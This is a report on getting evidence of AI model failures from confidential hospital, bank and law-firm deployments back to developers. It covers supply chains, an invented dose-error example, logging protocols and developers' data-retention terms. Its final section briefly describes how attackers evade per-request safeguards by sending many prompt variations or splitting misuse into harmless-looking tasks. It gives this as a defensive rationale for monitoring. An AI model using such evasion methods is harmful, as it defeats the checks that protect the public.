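# Getting failure data from privacy-constrained deployments back to AI model developers

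## Why do model failures in hospitals, banks and law firms not reach the developer?

Hospitals, banks and law firms increasingly use large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large collections of text, to summarise conversations, review contracts and draft letters. Few of these organisations train their own models. They rely on models trained by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and usually access them through another company's product. A doctor or lawyer who notices a model's mistake therefore has no direct contact with the people who could correct the model.

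Developers test their models before release, but no test covers every use. They also depend on field signal, which is information from real use about how a model performs or fails. Where the work is confidential, the evidence of a failure is typically a patient's record, a customer's account or a client's file, and the people who hold it have a duty not to share it. They may also not recognise it as evidence, because a weakness that shows up only once or twice a year at each site looks like bad luck there.

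### The chain of parties

The chain begins with the person the work concerns, such as a patient or a client. A user, such as a doctor, enters that person's information into the AI system. The user works for a deployer, the organisation that has adopted the system. The deployer often buys it from an application vendor, which builds products on a developer's model and often runs the model on the computers of a cloud host such as Microsoft or Amazon. The developer is at the far end of the chain. Information moves upstream when it travels from the user towards the developer.

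In practice, users have trouble tracing an AI product back to the developer of its model. In February 2026, Epic, whose records software has 42% of the hospital market, released AI Charting, a feature that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. A spokesperson said that Epic uses "a variety of different models" through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. A doctor who received a bad draft could not tell from that description whose model had written it. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic as its AI providers in its *Subprocessor List* (2026).

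Some chains between developer and user are shorter. JPMorgan built its own staff portal, LLM Suite, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 250,000 employees have access to it, according to CeFPro Connect, a site for finance professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic launched their own products for health-care organisations in January 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported.

An AI scribe drafts clinical notes from a conversation. When it makes an error, the evidence is spread out roughly as follows.

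| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | What the doctor said, and what happened afterwards | Sight of the draft note |
| Doctor (user) | What the note should have said | Knowledge of which model and version wrote it |
| Hospital (deployer) | The record, its own settings, results at its own site | Cases at other hospitals |
| Application vendor | Its own instructions to the model, the version in use, statistics across customers | The reason why a doctor changed a draft |
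| Cloud host | The traffic, and sometimes a short-lived copy | Any means of knowing which answers were wrong |
| Developer | The model, its training, its test results | The case itself |

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. The vendor measured how many words the physicians changed, but because of technical problems it could supply that figure for only 960 individual notes. The vendor could not tell from these counts which drafts the physicians had found errors in, because a changed word may be a correction or a matter of taste.

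Developers get little failure data from cloud hosts. Amazon states in *Data retention*, the documentation for its AWS Bedrock model service, that it does not share customers' content with the companies whose models it hosts. Harvey promised customers in its *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025) that AWS and Google would not store their material, an arrangement known as zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, the host has no record of a failure that it could send to the developer.

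Each party in an AI supply chain sees little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. This is how *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the "accountability horizon", a term the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues used in 2023. Developers and deployers each lack information the other has. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that developers understand the limits and known failure modes of their models but not how people will use them, while deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. The US standards institute heard much the same at its monitoring workshops, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

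### The weekly-dose example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Forty hospitals use a note-drafting model that sometimes writes "daily" for a drug that the patient should take once a week. Each hospital drafts 2,000 notes a year for patients on such drugs, and 1 note in 1,000 contains the error. Each hospital therefore sees about 2 cases a year and takes them for one-off mistakes, although the 80 cases across all the hospitals form a pattern.

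No single hospital has enough cases to detect the failure. If the errors fall at random, about five of the forty hospitals will see no cases in a given year, and about two will see five or more. Suppose also that notes written by people contain the same mistake half as often, once in 2,000. A hospital would then expect one case a year without the model, but by chance it would see two or more in roughly one year out of four, so two cases don't show that the model makes the mistake more often than people do. Across all forty hospitals, however, there would be 80 cases against an expected 40, and chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. That comparison requires both the 80 cases and the denominator, which is the number of uses in which the failure could have occurred, here 80,000 notes.

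The invented error resembles a real human one. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis and some other conditions take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The English National Health Service held an inquiry in 2000 after one such death, and similar cases have continued across Europe, according to *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate*. Safety bodies class the overdose as a "never event", meaning it should be preventable, yet *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* cites a US algorithm that found errors in 0.4% of dispensed packages. That figure is not directly comparable with the invented 1 in 1,000, which counts notes rather than packages, but it suggests that a hospital pharmacist who saw two such cases in a year could readily attribute them to human error.

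Evidence on real scribes makes the rest of the story plausible. At UC Davis, 19 of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues' examples include a wrong medication dose in the treatment plan and, with a milder rating, a conditional instruction that the scribe reduced to "take for one month". Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 143 unedited. The percentages are a poor guide to current products, and the kinds of error are more informative, because the participants were volunteers who rated their own visits and models have changed a good deal since 2024.

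Doctors also seem to expect some errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 52% of users considered the errors insignificant or minor. Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists who tried Epic's scribe report that it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". But "daily" in place of "weekly" doesn't look odd. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) argue that AI errors may be more uniform and less conspicuous than a clinician's own, and so harder to catch in routine review. They did not measure this, but the weekly-dose error is the sort of case they have in mind.

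### Failures, near misses, incidents and weaknesses

A failure is a single output that is wrong or unfit for its purpose, such as one note with "daily" in it. A flaw is the condition that makes such failures possible. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines flaws broadly as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can meet this definition before it has hurt anyone.

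An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, loss or a breach of policy. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential ones "AI hazards". A near miss is a failure that someone caught before it did harm. For example, it is a near miss if the doctor changes "daily" to "weekly" before signing, or if the pharmacist phones to query the prescription, but an incident if the patient takes the drug every day and falls ill. A wrong note that nobody catches and that does no harm is still a failure, though it doesn't fit either term neatly.

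Near misses are more common than harm, so *Applying machine learning to explore the association between biological stress and near misses in emergency medicine residents* treats them as a reliable marker of overall safety. If doctors and pharmacists catch most of the 80 weekly-dose errors, a reporting channel that accepts only incidents will miss most of them.

A systemic weakness is a fault in the model that recurs across deployers. The weekly-dose example assumes such a fault. In practice, someone would have to establish that the model caused the failure, which is harder than it sounds.

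### Model, product, set-up or workflow

A note that says "daily" instead of "weekly" can have several causes. The model may receive a perfect transcript and still write "daily", or the speech recogniser may have dropped "weekly" from the transcript. The vendor's software may transfer the model's text to a form that sets the frequency to once a day by default, or the hospital's own template may ask for all doses per day. Whatever the cause, more errors will get through if doctors have only thirty seconds to sign a note. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) similarly sorts fifteen types of failure into reasoning failures inside the model, failures in the input and context, and failures in the surrounding system. Only the first group is clearly the developer's responsibility to fix.

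The cause of a failure is difficult to isolate because several parties write instructions for the same model. Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions on how the model should behave) without the others seeing it. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a model that begins to show bias, where an organisation cannot determine whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the interaction between them.

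Failures can be hard to trace even when one company controls the whole chain. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had become worse at programming. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its own products: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited the length of answers. The API through which other companies use the same models was unaffected. At first, Anthropic's engineers found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and their own tests did not reproduce the problems. Those engineers could inspect every layer, which nobody can do when a hospital, a vendor, a host and a developer each control one.

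Recurrence across sites is good evidence of a shared cause, but that cause may not be the model. If all forty hospitals bought the same scribe from the same vendor, the vendor's prompt would explain the 80 cases just as well. Cases from two vendors who use the same model, or a test of the model without either vendor's instructions, would help to show whether the model or the prompt is at fault.

Deployers can also fix a problem themselves. *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper from JPMorganChase, describes a framework that finds and limits invented facts and other failures separately for each of the bank's uses. Such guardrails protect the bank's staff and customers, but they do not by themselves give the developer any information, and another bank with the same problem has to solve it again.

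### Useful detail and confidential detail

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the location. A hospital could usually report these facts without mentioning a patient, provided its vendor disclosed them. But most existing reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

The details that make a failure useful to an engineer are often confidential. An engineer who wants to know why the model wrote "daily" will want the doctor's exact words, whatever the patient said in between and the rest of the medication list. This material describes an identifiable person's illness. In a law firm, the odd drafting of a clause may confuse the model, and the clause may belong to an unannounced merger.

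Anthropic has had a similar problem internally. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), internal privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, which kept them from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. In the 2026 episode, Anthropic credited the eventual fix to users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Doctors cannot share consultations the way programmers can often share code.

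The dilemma is worse for some faults than others. If the model writes "daily" whenever a weekly drug appears in a long list, a hospital could invent a patient with such a list and send the developer the invented record. But someone must first work out that the length of the list matters, and a person with only two cases to look at may well guess wrong.

Four methods for getting around the obstacle come up repeatedly. De-identification means removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably tie a record to a person. The hospital would remove the patient's name, dates and other identifying details from the transcript before sending it. In federated evaluation, each hospital keeps its records, runs the same test of the model on them, and sends out only the score.

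Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding random noise. Modest noise might turn the total of 80 into 77 or 84, which would still reveal the pattern, but the same noise would hide one hospital's count of 2. An incident database is a shared, often public, collection of AI failure reports that others can search for similar cases. It depends on someone recognising a failure and writing it down, and in the weekly-dose example no hospital has yet seen a reason to report one.

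## How does a deployer notice a failure and record it well enough to report?

A hospital can give engineers a useful report of a failure only if someone notices the failure and keeps the details. ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

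These figures reflect what respondents knew about, so they aren't an error rate. The 35% are the most relevant group here because tracking such errors is close to the core of their jobs. Respondents encountered ambient scribes, the kind of tool in the weekly-dose example, more often than any other AI tool.

### Why failures go unnoticed

The doctor who reviews a draft has the best chance of catching an error in it. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

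The study was small and looked at replies to messages, not clinical notes. But errors were far more common in it than in the weekly-dose example, and people tend to be worse at spotting rare errors. The example assumes that each hospital notices both of its errors. If doctors missed three quarters of the errors and nobody else caught them, the forty hospitals would notice 20 of the 80, and an average hospital would notice one every two years.

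A doctor who notices a problem may not connect it with AI. MedStar Health, a US hospital group, lets staff mark a possible AI problem in its safety-reporting system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors research, called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Joyce, Economou and Silcox's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm in ordinary care, but they rarely know that an AI tool was involved.

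Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in a hospital, an AI flag in existing safety reports, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for odd outputs. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing such a flag and has clinicians with AI expertise review some of the reports. These measures are cheap and probably worth having. But a thumbs-down doesn't record the correct answer, so in the weekly-dose example someone would still have to open the patient's record to find out that the frequency was wrong.

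Hospitals could also look for failures without waiting for reports, for example by comparing each draft with the signed note and picking out edits that change how often a patient takes a drug. That would be more informative than the word counts at UC Davis, but it would miss every error that the doctor signed unchanged. The hospital could find those by comparing the notes with its prescriptions, but somebody would first have to think of checking weekly drugs.

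A second AI model could review the drafts more broadly, a technique usually called *LLM-as-a-Judge*. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that overly favourable judgments can give false reassurance about fluent but wrong text. Most of the evidence for such judges comes from archived cases and benchmarks, not trials in live care.

Many failures stay hidden for weeks, even among those that eventually become public. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and one researcher assembled it. It also cannot include failures that nobody found, so the true share of silent failures could well be higher.

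### What a log contains

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates a nine-field record each time a medical AI model runs. MedLog is modelled on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to record events. Hospitals' record systems already log who opened which patient's file, but not the use of AI models.

| Field | Contents | Confidential information |
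|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, time, server | Little, though an exact time may point to a particular visit |
| Model | Model, version, links to its documentation | None about patients |
| User | The software that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Identity of the clinician, or of a patient who uses the tool directly |
| Target | The patient or insurance claim that the output concerns | Patient or claim number |
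| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data | Often the whole consultation |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning, retrieved documents, confidence scores | Anything the model took from the patient's record |
| Outputs | The draft, score or recommendation that people see | Clinical details |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient | Clinical details |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments | Possibly, in free text |

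The software builds the record in stages. When a scribe starts a note, the first message stores the header, model, user, target and inputs under an event number. Later messages add the remaining fields under the same number. A record exists even if the model crashes before it answers.

Outcomes and feedback come last because they don't exist yet when the model runs. A doctor may correct "daily" within minutes, while a pharmacist may query the prescription the next day. If both miss the error, the patient may fall ill weeks later and go to a different hospital. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes take years to appear and are recorded in other organisations' systems. Even a recorded outcome may have had another cause, so they recommend recording how strongly it is linked to the model's output.

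They tested the protocol in four places:

| Place | Task of the model | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Detect worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego, US | Answer questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
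| New York, US | Predict missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Only San Diego used a large language model, and none of the four models drafted notes. The results are good evidence that hospitals can keep such logs, but weaker evidence that the logs would reveal a mistake like the weekly dose error.

The New York hospital had the easiest task, because it recorded whether each patient turned up. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, although the model had predicted 31.7%. Evening appointments made up just 0.07% of the predictions, so a smaller hospital might never have had enough of them to see the gap. In Ho Chi Minh City, feedback depended on clinicians writing comments, which they did for 1,105 of the 3,406 records. The alerts there went to a study doctor who was not treating the patients, a role that most wards don't have.

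In San Diego, the system asked the model each question seven times and measured how often the answers agreed. Average agreement was 95.4%, but it fell to 86.4% when the model identified an infection from doctors' notes. A reviewer can use disagreement to find doubtful answers even when nobody knows the right one, but this check would miss an error that the model repeated every time, such as writing "daily" in all seven answers.

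### Alarms and fading risk scores in Bern

BEACON, the intensive-care model in Bern, recalculated each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour after admission, which confirmed their reports. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Because of this, and because doctors already watch new patients closely, the hospital stopped notifying physicians of alerts from the first hour.

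The log also exposed a problem that nobody at the bedside had seen. BEACON's risk score fell as a patient's laboratory results got older, even when the patient was about to deteriorate. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test (a blood test that helps detect circulatory failure) was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

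This probably happened because doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. Without a new test, its score drifted down. A clinician could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient.

Researchers had anticipated this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their analysis excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst. Noori and colleagues made a change to address the early alarms but describe no comparable correction for the fading scores.

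BEACON may also have influenced the data it relied on. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, against 60% of comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the clinicians may have noticed the same deterioration independently. The model also predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.87 for men on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

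Bern had an advantage that most deployers lack. Its records went in encrypted form to a secure research environment at ETH Zurich, and the researchers who analysed them knew how the model's builders had trained and tested it. They needed both the log and that knowledge to explain the declining scores. With a commercial scribe, the developer has that knowledge, but the hospital has the log, if anyone does.

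### What a usable report contains

A developer can usually start investigating a failure with seven items rather than the whole log. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the weekly-dose example.

| Item | Weekly-dose entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model version, with the date and time of the draft |
| Access route | The vendor's scribe, its release number and the cloud host |
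| Input, or a reproduction of it | A made-up consultation in which a doctor lists nine drugs, including weekly methotrexate; the scribe writes "daily" in 14 of 200 runs |
| Output | "Methotrexate 15 mg daily" |
| Correct answer | "Methotrexate 15 mg once a week", as the doctor said |
| Consequence | Near miss: the pharmacist queried the prescription and the patient took no wrong dose |
| Denominator | 2 known cases in 2,000 notes for patients on weekly drugs, over one year |

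A failure report needs to include the access route because a fault can affect one product and not another, as happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. Engineers who received a report naming only "Claude" would have had to check several products.

The reproduction is the most valuable item and often the hardest to produce. If the error appeared once in 1,000 runs of an ordinary consultation, the hospital would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the made-up consultation contains whatever triggers the error, and the rate rises to 7% as in the table, about 40 runs would be enough. The engineer could then run the same consultation on a corrected model and see whether the rate falls.

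The denominator requires a reliable log of use. Duke's health system has one for Scout, its AI tool for searching and summarising patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Each task has its own log entry, tied to one user, one patient record and one response. The researchers first had to remove 1,706 duplicate or suspect entries, and a separate export of Scout use contained 101 fewer users.

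But total use is rarely the right denominator. Most of a scribe's notes concern patients who take no weekly drugs, and including them would make the error look much rarer than it is. The hospital can use its prescription records to count the notes for patients who do take them. The number of known cases is less reliable because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. A report should say how the hospital found those errors, so that the developer does not treat a minimum count as an estimate of the total.

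### Is the model at fault?

In the weekly-dose example, the hospital or its vendor can narrow down the cause by checking the text at each stage. If "once a week" is missing from the transcript, the fault is probably in the speech recogniser. If the transcript is correct, they can then compare the model's raw text with the note that appeared on the doctor's screen. A change from "weekly" to "daily" between the two would point to the vendor's software.

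If the model itself wrote "daily", its instructions may still have caused the error. The vendor can rerun the same transcript without the hospital's template, then without the vendor's own prompt, and then on an earlier version of the model, changing one thing at a time. A small difference, such as 14 errors in 200 runs with the template and 11 without it, could easily be chance. But if the errors disappear without the template, the hospital can fix the problem itself. If the error persists without either set of instructions, it is much more likely to come from the model.

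These comparisons depend on records from inside the product. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, which makes many model calls during a consultation and uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It keeps separate logs of the requests and responses at each stage. Without such logs, a hospital might not know which developer to contact.

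A hospital can also keep a dated list of the changes it knows about and check whether the errors began after one of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and document collections change. Bajaj points out that a provider may also update a model without telling its customers.

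Clalit Health Services in Israel found a clearly local cause this way. It used a model to predict which patients were likely to need hospital care, and in mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit that Clalit had introduced in March. The effect on predictions was small. After 18 months, the risk scores of about 1% of patients would have moved by more than one percentage point. The model had not changed, so a report to its developer would have led someone to look for the cause in the wrong place.

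Some faults arise in the infrastructure that runs the model, not in the model itself or the deployer's systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the 2025 Claude bugs arose in infrastructure that spanned three hardware platforms. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that its tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. So a hospital that cannot reproduce an error should still report it, with the exact time, because the developer may be able to match that time to a fault in its servers.

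### The privacy cost of keeping logs

A full log creates its own privacy risk because it puts patients' conversations, doctors' corrections and medical outcomes in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them. Noori and colleagues accept that hospitals would have to protect MedLog as strictly as patient records. They suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copying it, and keeping the full log inside the hospital.

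The MedLog proposal also includes ways to collect less data. A hospital could keep full details during a pilot and after each major update, then record only a sample or cases that meet a risk criterion. It could also delete detailed records early and keep summaries longer. The smallest version of MedLog stores only the header, model and outputs. In the weekly-dose example, that record would include the model version and the incorrect word "daily", but not the doctor's words that prove the error.

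Sampling works badly for rare failures. If each hospital kept full details for a random 5% of notes, it would have about a 10% chance of keeping at least one of its two weekly-dose cases. All forty hospitals together would keep about 4 of the 80. A rule to keep every note that mentions a weekly drug would save them all, but someone would first have to suspect that weekly drugs were a problem. Noori and colleagues warn that risk-based sampling favours cases that people already consider unusual.

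A reasonable compromise would be to keep all records for a few weeks, and to keep any record that a doctor corrects or a pharmacist queries for longer. That would preserve most of the near misses that people catch, but it would lose the details of an error discovered only when a patient fell ill months later.

### Records in banks and law firms

FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, suggests in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that firms monitor their AI tools. This may include storing prompts and outputs for troubleshooting and tracking "which model version was used and when". Those records would cover several of the seven items. But FINRA offers these practices as something firms "may want to consider", and its guidance is for broker-dealers rather than banks in general. The report also doesn't show how many firms keep such logs.

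A bank may need records of its own decisions as well. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a bank adapts a developer's model with past customer-service transcripts and uses it to answer questions about mortgages. When something goes wrong, investigators need to know whether anyone applied emergency fixes and who authorised them. Because the bank has altered the model, it would have to rule out its own changes before blaming the developer.

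Little public information exists about what law firms record. The best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, became public through a court's sanctions in 2023, after a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj observes that the lawyer's review did nothing to distinguish real case names from false ones. Lawyers can look up a citation in a database, but they have no similar check for a badly drafted clause in a confidential contract, and they may not notice the fault until the parties disagree about what the clause means.

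## What do developers see today of use in confidential settings?

If a hospital's AI scribe sends its requests to the developer's own servers, the consultation and the faulty note both pass through those servers, even when nobody at the hospital notices the mistake. The developer could in principle find the error without a report, but in practice that depends on how long it keeps the text, who may read it and for what purpose. Those terms vary with how the hospital accesses the model, and under some arrangements the text never reaches the developer.

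### The developer's own interface

Businesses usually connect their software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on API data unless the customer opts in. The same default applies to ChatGPT business plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

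A developer that promises not to train on text may still keep it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as possible fraud. Anthropic's terms are less clear. Its documentation says it does not keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models, but its customer console labels 30-day retention "standard".

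If all forty hospitals in the weekly-dose example used a model with 30-day logs, the developer would hold six or seven of the year's 80 faulty notes at any one time, with nothing to mark them as faulty. OpenAI keeps its logs to enforce its usage policies, and a classifier that looks for hacking or fraud would not be expected to flag a note about methotrexate.

Even under ZDR, the developer keeps some information. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if they flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law obliges it to report. It also collects usage statistics and other account data that contain no customer content. Those statistics could show how many requests a scribe company made, but not how many concerned patients on weekly drugs, which is the denominator needed to calculate a failure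 rate for those requests.

Customers can also use features that ZDR doesn't cover without meaning to. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. In most cases, it does not block ZDR customers from using these features. OpenAI's endpoint for running evaluations also stores data until the customer deletes it. A hospital that uploaded real consultations to that endpoint to test a model would leave copies with OpenAI despite its ZDR arrangement.

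### Contracts for health data

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a contract with any company that handles protected health information (PHI) on its behalf. Anthropic often keeps as much text under these contracts as under its ordinary terms. Its HIPAA-ready API is an alternative to ZDR and runs on standard retention, as the table in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* shows. The contract adds encryption, access controls and audit logs, but does not require immediate deletion. A hospital with such a contract may therefore leave more text with Anthropic than a bank with ZDR does.

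OpenAI's terms also allow it to retain PHI in some circumstances, provided the customer has signed its health-care addendum and OpenAI has set up the account accordingly.

An error is still hard to report even when the developer already holds the text. According to its documentation, Anthropic does not expect PHI in support tickets. Its HIPAA contract also excludes the Console, the web page where an engineer could paste in a prompt and run it again. A hospital would have to use a made-up patient case to report the weekly-dose error through either, even though Anthropic might still have the real consultation on its servers.

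### Feedback buttons

A feedback button gives the developer a user's opinion that an answer was bad, which its logs lack. It may also give engineers more access to the conversation, as it apparently did during Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs.

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to be careful with feedback buttons. One press may send a whole consultation or a client's contract to people who could not otherwise read it, and the user may think they are only submitting a rating. An administrator would want to know what the button sends before letting staff use it.

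A model API has no built-in feedback button. If an AI scribe has a thumbs-down button, the application vendor built it and receives the clicks. The model developer sees them only if the vendor passes them on.

### Cloud hosts

On Amazon Bedrock, the customer chooses a retention mode for each region or project. AWS currently documents five.

| Mode | What AWS may keep | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
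| none | Nothing | Nobody |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires, for safety and abuse prevention | The developer receives nothing |
| aws_review | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS staff |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | The same as aws_review | AWS staff, if the model requires it |
| inherit | Whatever the broader setting allows | Depends on that setting |

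The mode limits how much retention and review a customer permits, but each model has its own minimum requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 requires no retention, so AWS keeps no data from its use even if the customer has chosen aws_review. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require human review, so Bedrock refuses requests to them from a customer who has chosen "none", unless AWS has approved that customer for zero data retention (ZDR) on the model.

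A customer who selects the fourth mode, provider_data_share, permits AWS to share content with the developer, but AWS does not currently do so. Anthropic requires human review of Fable traffic on Bedrock, so this review happens without Anthropic receiving the traffic. An AWS reviewer might come across a note that says "daily" instead of "weekly", but would be looking for abuse and would probably not know what the doctor had prescribed.

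Cloud routes are easy to confuse. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data under the same retention policy as its own API. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data. A hospital that knows only that its scribe runs "on AWS" cannot tell whether the developer has a copy of its notes.

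### Application vendors

When a hospital buys a scribe, the vendor's contract with the developer or cloud host determines what the developer may keep, and the hospital may never see that contract. ZDR does not pass automatically from one organisation to another. Anthropic switches it on separately for each one, though its *Covered Models* says that certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers under agreed terms.

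Even a developer that holds the text may have trouble telling which of a vendor's customers it came from. If all forty hospitals used the same scribe, their requests could reach the developer as traffic from one account. The developer would then see the combined volume, which helps with counting, but it might not be able to tell whether an error occurred at many hospitals or only at one with an unusual template. Anthropic's API has a feature called user profiles that lets a vendor supply information about its end customers, but hospitals' vendors are not allowed to put PHI in it.

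### Open weights

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers and send no prompts, answers or usage statistics back to the developer. The developer may know roughly how many times people have downloaded the weights, but one download can serve a single researcher or an entire hospital group.

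This route protects confidentiality best but gives developers the least information about failures in the field. In the weekly-dose example, the developer would have neither the 80 errors nor the 80,000 notes. It might not know that any hospital used its model. Hospitals may also have retrained the model or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, so a fault in their copies may not exist in the original.

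Open weights do make a failure easier to investigate on site. The hospital can keep the exact version that made the error and run it repeatedly on the real transcript, since nothing leaves the building. It could then work out what triggers the error and send the developer an invented consultation that reproduces it. The developer would depend entirely on the hospital choosing to do that work.

The table shows what the developer would have on each route if nobody reported the weekly-dose error.

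| Route | What the developer may keep | What it would know of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own API, standard terms | Prompts and answers, typically for up to 30 days | It has the text, but no sign that the text is wrong |
| Its own API, ZDR | Usage statistics, classifier results and, in some cases, flagged text | Almost nothing |
| Its own API, HIPAA contract | With Anthropic, the same text as under standard terms | The same as under standard terms |
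| Amazon Bedrock | No prompts or answers | Nothing |
| Application vendor's product | Whatever the vendor's contracts allow | Often less than the vendor |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing |

### The 2026 dispute over retention

In 2026, a dispute between developers and their customers changed these terms. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, with more safeguards on Fable. It required 30 days' data retention for both on every platform. The rule mainly affected organisations with ZDR, because most others already accepted some retention.

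Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work, or split an espionage campaign into many harmless-looking tasks. A system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic later added that some business customers' credentials had been stolen, and that it could not easily detect this without monitoring traffic over time.

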